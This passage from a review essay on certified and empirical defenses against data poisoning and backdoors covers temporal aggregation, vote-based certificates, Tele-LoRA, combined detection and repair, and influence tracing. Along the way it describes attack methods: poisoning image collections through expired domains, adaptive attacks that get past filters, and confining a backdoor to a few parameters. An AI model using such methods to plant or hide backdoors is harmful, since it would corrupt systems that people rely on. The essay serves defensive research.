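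Their defense, temporal aggregation, also uses a vote, but it divides the data by date. In the simplest version, the developer trains one model on each month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that began in the last five months can affect only the latest five models. Suppose that, for a headline, 13 of the other 19 models vote "politics", four vote "travel" and two vote for something else. Even if the attacker controls all five recent models, "travel" gets at most nine votes, so the prediction stays "politics". If the limit is instead on how long the attack lasts, the proof covers every possible stretch of consecutive months.

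Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. An undefended model trained on the latest month was 54.1% accurate. Temporal aggregation with 24 monthly models lost little accuracy, and it certified the correct category for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. An average month had about 2,700 headlines, so six months of data contained roughly 16,000, whereas a certificate that counts examples could cover at most 12 changes with 24 models.

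Temporal aggregation also adds little training computation if the developer would retrain every month anyway, because the developer keeps the older models and trains only one new one. All the models can share a pretrained network that converts headlines into representations. This keeps the vote fast, but the certificate does not cover the shared network.

News suits this method because it changes quickly, so old data has limited use. But for headlines in the "travel" category, accuracy was 52% after training on one month of data and 62% after training on twelve. Splitting such data by month therefore lowers accuracy, as using small shards does. An attacker who began two years earlier could also have poisoned all 24 models.

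The proof also assumes that attackers can't set the dates of their examples. That is reasonable for a newspaper's archive, where the publisher records the date. The assumption fails for image collections like those Carlini and colleagues studied if the developer dates each image by when its address first appeared in the collection. Someone who buys an expired domain can then replace an old image with a poisoned one that keeps the old date. Using the download date avoids this, but if the developer downloads the whole collection at once, every image has the same date and the data can't be divided by date.

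## How far has research moved toward certified methods, and is the move justified?

Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, describes "a marked shift" from empirical to certified defenses in recent years. The evidence supports the claim that researchers were publishing more certified defenses by 2023, but not that these defenses made up a growing share of the research. Hammoudeh cites five papers from 2017 to 2023 for the shift, and also writes that most existing defenses are empirical.

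### Counting certified papers

The survey by Abad and colleagues lists 183 papers on backdoor defenses, 181 of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. Thirteen have "certified", "provable" or a related word in the title. Wang and Feizi's paper on temporal aggregation also includes a proof, although its title has none of these words. These 14 papers make up 8% of the total. The table covers the 181 conference papers.

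| Years | Backdoor defense papers | Papers with a proof | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020–2022 | 42 | 5 | 12% |
| 2023 | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| 2024–2025 | 84 | 3 | 4% |

The number of defense papers with a proof rose from one in 2020 to six in 2023, while the total number of defense papers rose from three to 51. Certified research grew with the field but did not displace other work. Of the 84 papers from 2024 and 2025, three had a proof, compared with about ten if the share had stayed at its 2023 level of 12%.

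This count is rough. It relies on titles, which don't always reveal that a paper contains a proof and don't show how much a proof covers. The list leaves out journals, other conferences and NeurIPS 2025, and it concentrates on backdoors, whereas many certificates address poisoning without triggers. It also lacks BagFlip, a certified backdoor defense from NeurIPS 2022 that belongs on it. A few missed certified papers could account for much of the recent fall in the share, but adding even ten would raise the total share only to about 12%.

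The three most recent papers on certified defenses on the list, from 2024 and 2025, extend proofs to new settings. Two cover defenses for models that process text, and the third concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

Government-funded research has also been mostly empirical. In their final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues give certified mitigation a single paragraph, with no results from the program. In it, they criticize most other methods as ad hoc and call for more work with a theoretical basis.

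### The argument for certificates

Supporters of certification often point to the history of evasion attacks, which change only the input to a finished model. Some early defenses, often unintentionally, made the model's gradients useless for finding harmful changes. Standard attacks relied on those gradients, so the defenses did well in tests until attackers adapted and easily got past them. Hammoudeh considers the brittleness of such defenses a main reason researchers began to look for certificates. He also cites a comparison of today's defenses to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave that field a mathematical foundation in the 1940s.

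Reese and colleagues describe a similar "cat-and-mouse" dynamic for backdoors, in which adaptive attacks keep breaking defenses based on rules of thumb. A proof ends this cycle for attacks that fit its assumptions, because it covers new triggers as well as known ones.

Certificates also depend less on the details of an attack. Hammoudeh notes that most empirical defenses assume a particular type of data, architecture, optimizer or training method. A certificate for a budget of r changes holds whatever caused them, so it also covers up to r labeling mistakes or faulty measurements. Reese and colleagues call certified strategies "domain-agnostic". The proof for a vote over shards does apply in any domain, but it is much less useful for photographs than for handwritten digits.

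Finally, a certificate gives the user a number to act on. Suppose 200 volunteers each contribute five training examples, and the developer is confident that at most four of them are malicious, so at most 20 examples are poisoned. The developer can then act automatically on predictions with a certified radius of at least 20 and send the rest to a human reviewer. An attack success rate of 2% in tests of six known attacks doesn't support such a rule. A bound on the average error doesn't either, because, as Hammoudeh points out for regression, it doesn't show how robust any particular prediction is.

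#### Three requirements

In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues say a defense should ideally produce effective certificates, cover attacks with and without triggers, and work with any kind of model. They argue that earlier methods all sacrifice at least one of these goals. The table summarizes their assessment of the certified methods.

| Earlier certified approach | Effective certificates | Covers triggers | Works with any model |
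|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision trees | Yes | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues designed BagFlip to meet all three requirements, but it meets the first only on easier data. Its certified radius was almost zero on the full CIFAR-10 task.

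Hammoudeh describes another way to cover triggers, feature partition aggregation. Each model trains on every example but uses only some of its features, such as a fraction of the pixels, whereas in a vote over shards each model trains on only some of the examples. Each pixel influences one model, so if the winning label leads by 19 votes, an attacker who controls any nine pixels cannot change the prediction, even by altering those pixels in every training image and in the test image.

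This removes the main weakness of the certificates described earlier, the limit on the number of poisoned examples, but it limits the size of the trigger instead. A certificate for nine pixels does not cover a 16-pixel white square. It also does not cover changed labels, such as photographs of cats relabeled as "dog", because every model trains on the same labels.

### The argument for empirical defenses

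Empirical methods are easier to apply to large models. For example, Tele-LoRA, a TrojAI team's method, examines a language model's activations on harmless sentences and computes a small correction to the model's weights that should suppress a backdoor. This requires running the large model but not training it, and the network that computes the correction has only 30,000 parameters. However, that network learns from models with known backdoors, so it works only if an unknown backdoor resembles them. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean.

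Empirical defenses can also address threats that certificates do not cover. A developer who downloads a checkpoint has no training set to divide into shards, but can still search for triggers, examine the weights or monitor the model's behavior.

#### Attackers who must avoid both detection and repair

Empirical defenses can make attacks harder even if each has weaknesses. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers underestimate this effect because they study detection and repair separately. More poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Suppose a backdoor survives repair only if the attacker poisons at least 500 images, and a detector catches any attack that uses 300 or more. An attacker facing only one defense can choose an amount of poison that works, but no amount works against both.

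To test the idea, Lukas and Kerschbaum developed a new repair method and a new detector, both of which need a small set of trusted, labeled images. For the repair, the defender makes a copy of the suspect model and trains it on the trusted images to minimize

classification loss + λ_S · S + λ_P · ‖θ* − θ̃‖,

where θ̃ stands for the original parameters and θ* for those of the copy. The last term keeps the parameters close to their original values, which helps to preserve accuracy. The term S is large when the copy still arranges the classes as the original did. To compute it, the defender averages the representations of the trusted images in each class and compares the directions between these averages in the two models.

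Training therefore moves the representations of ordinary dogs away from their old position. The trusted images contain no triggers, so Lukas and Kerschbaum expect the representation of a cat with a white square to stay roughly where it was. That representation is then no longer close to those of dogs, so the backdoor stops working.

The detector uses the repaired copy to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. When Lukas and Kerschbaum ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model, it found a pattern that resembled an airplane and made the model output "airplane", although no attacker had planted it. A natural weakness like this should fool both the suspect model and the repaired copy. The detector therefore looks for patterns that fool the suspect model but not the repaired copy.

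The researchers tested six existing poisoning attacks, including the two that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat latent separability. On CIFAR-10, the repair removed all the backdoors with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, or 500 images. On ImageNet it needed 2.5%, or about 31,000 images. Accuracy fell by at most 2%. When the researchers varied the number of poisoned images, they found the trade-off they had expected. They conclude that an attacker who must avoid both detection and repair is "substantially less threatening".

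This is good evidence that combining defenses helps, but the numbers 500 and 300 in the example above would not be fixed in practice. A better trigger might survive repair with less poison or avoid detection with more, and testing six attacks can't rule out such a trigger. Training large models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers planted backdoors in CLIP, a model that connects images with text, by fine-tuning a trained checkpoint. The CLIP results may not apply to poison present from the start of training. Across the experiments, attacks on larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove.

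The trade-off also depends on the attacker having no control over training. Lukas and Kerschbaum built a second kind of attack in which the attacker trains the model, alternating between updating all the parameters on clean images and updating only a small random subset of them on images with the trigger. This confines the backdoor to few parameters, so removing it requires larger changes to those parameters. These backdoors were harder to detect and repair than those from poisoned data.

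### Using both

Hammoudeh presents certified and empirical defenses as complementary. In principle, a certificate can rule out small attacks and a detector can catch large ones, but current methods leave a wide gap between the two. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation covers at most nine changes, while the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues got 150 mislabeled images past the filters. An attacker with a few hundred images may therefore be too strong for the certificate and still hard for the filters to detect.

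Voting may offer some protection within this gap, because an ensemble can resist attacks that its certificate doesn't cover, as one did in Ghitu and Wicker's test with preference data. This is a reason to use voting even where the certified budgets look too small.

Certificates can also improve models that don't use voting. Sosnin and colleagues' methods analyze ordinary gradient-based training, so a developer can calculate how much damage a given amount of poison could do under different batch sizes or clipping limits. They can then train a single model with the safest settings that still give acceptable accuracy. This takes less computation than running hundreds of models for every input, but so far these methods give useful bounds only for small networks or when training adjusts only part of a larger one.

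#### Tracing an attack to its source

Hammoudeh also proposes forensic defenses, which are meant to reveal what an attacker is trying to do. His method estimates how much each training example influenced the model's prediction on a particular input. If a few examples had an unusually large influence, that input is probably the target of an attack. The defender can then remove those examples and retrain.

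Earlier estimates of influence often missed the poison because they typically multiply the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the test input, and the gradient of an example the model has already learned is very short. If two training gradients point in the same direction as the test gradient, but one has length 10 and the other 0.01, the first appears 1,000 times as influential. Dividing each gradient by its length makes the two estimates equal.

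Hammoudeh tested this correction on a model that distinguished frogs from a mixed class of airplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set contained 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes and 150 zeros. Those zeros should matter most when the model classifies a new zero, but existing estimators consistently failed to rank them highly. The corrected versions all did better, in one case improving a standard score for such rankings by a factor of 25. The full method worked on speech, text and images. Removing the suspicious examples worked about as well against one adaptive attack on images, which the inventors designed themselves, as it did against the standard attack, but the method provides no guarantee.

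If a company knows what an attacker wants, it may be able to stop the attack without changing the model. Hammoudeh gives the example of email spammers, whom defenders can stop by cutting off their access to payment processors.

#### Official guidance

Official advice also favors several layers of protection. Reese and colleagues write that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs, using ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring continuously. They also want organizations to have a dedicated team or "certification body" test models thoroughly before critical use, but this would not involve mathematical proof. For models already in use, they suggest a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs immediately and a slower process that later examines those inputs and corrects the model.

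Neither these measures nor the comparison with the original weights in Microsoft's 2026 guidance proves that the model is free of backdoors. This fits NIST's description of many advances in the field as empirical.

Research on certificates is therefore justified as an addition to these measures, not a replacement. Certificates are most useful when a developer fine-tunes a trusted model on a fairly small dataset that outsiders helped to create, as in the experiment with tool calls, and least useful when the model itself comes from an unknown source. Good records of where data came from make certificates easier to use, because the developer no longer has to guess how much poison to expect. If a developer knows that untrusted sources supplied at most 200 examples, and that nobody could alter the rest, a certified budget of 200 is enough.
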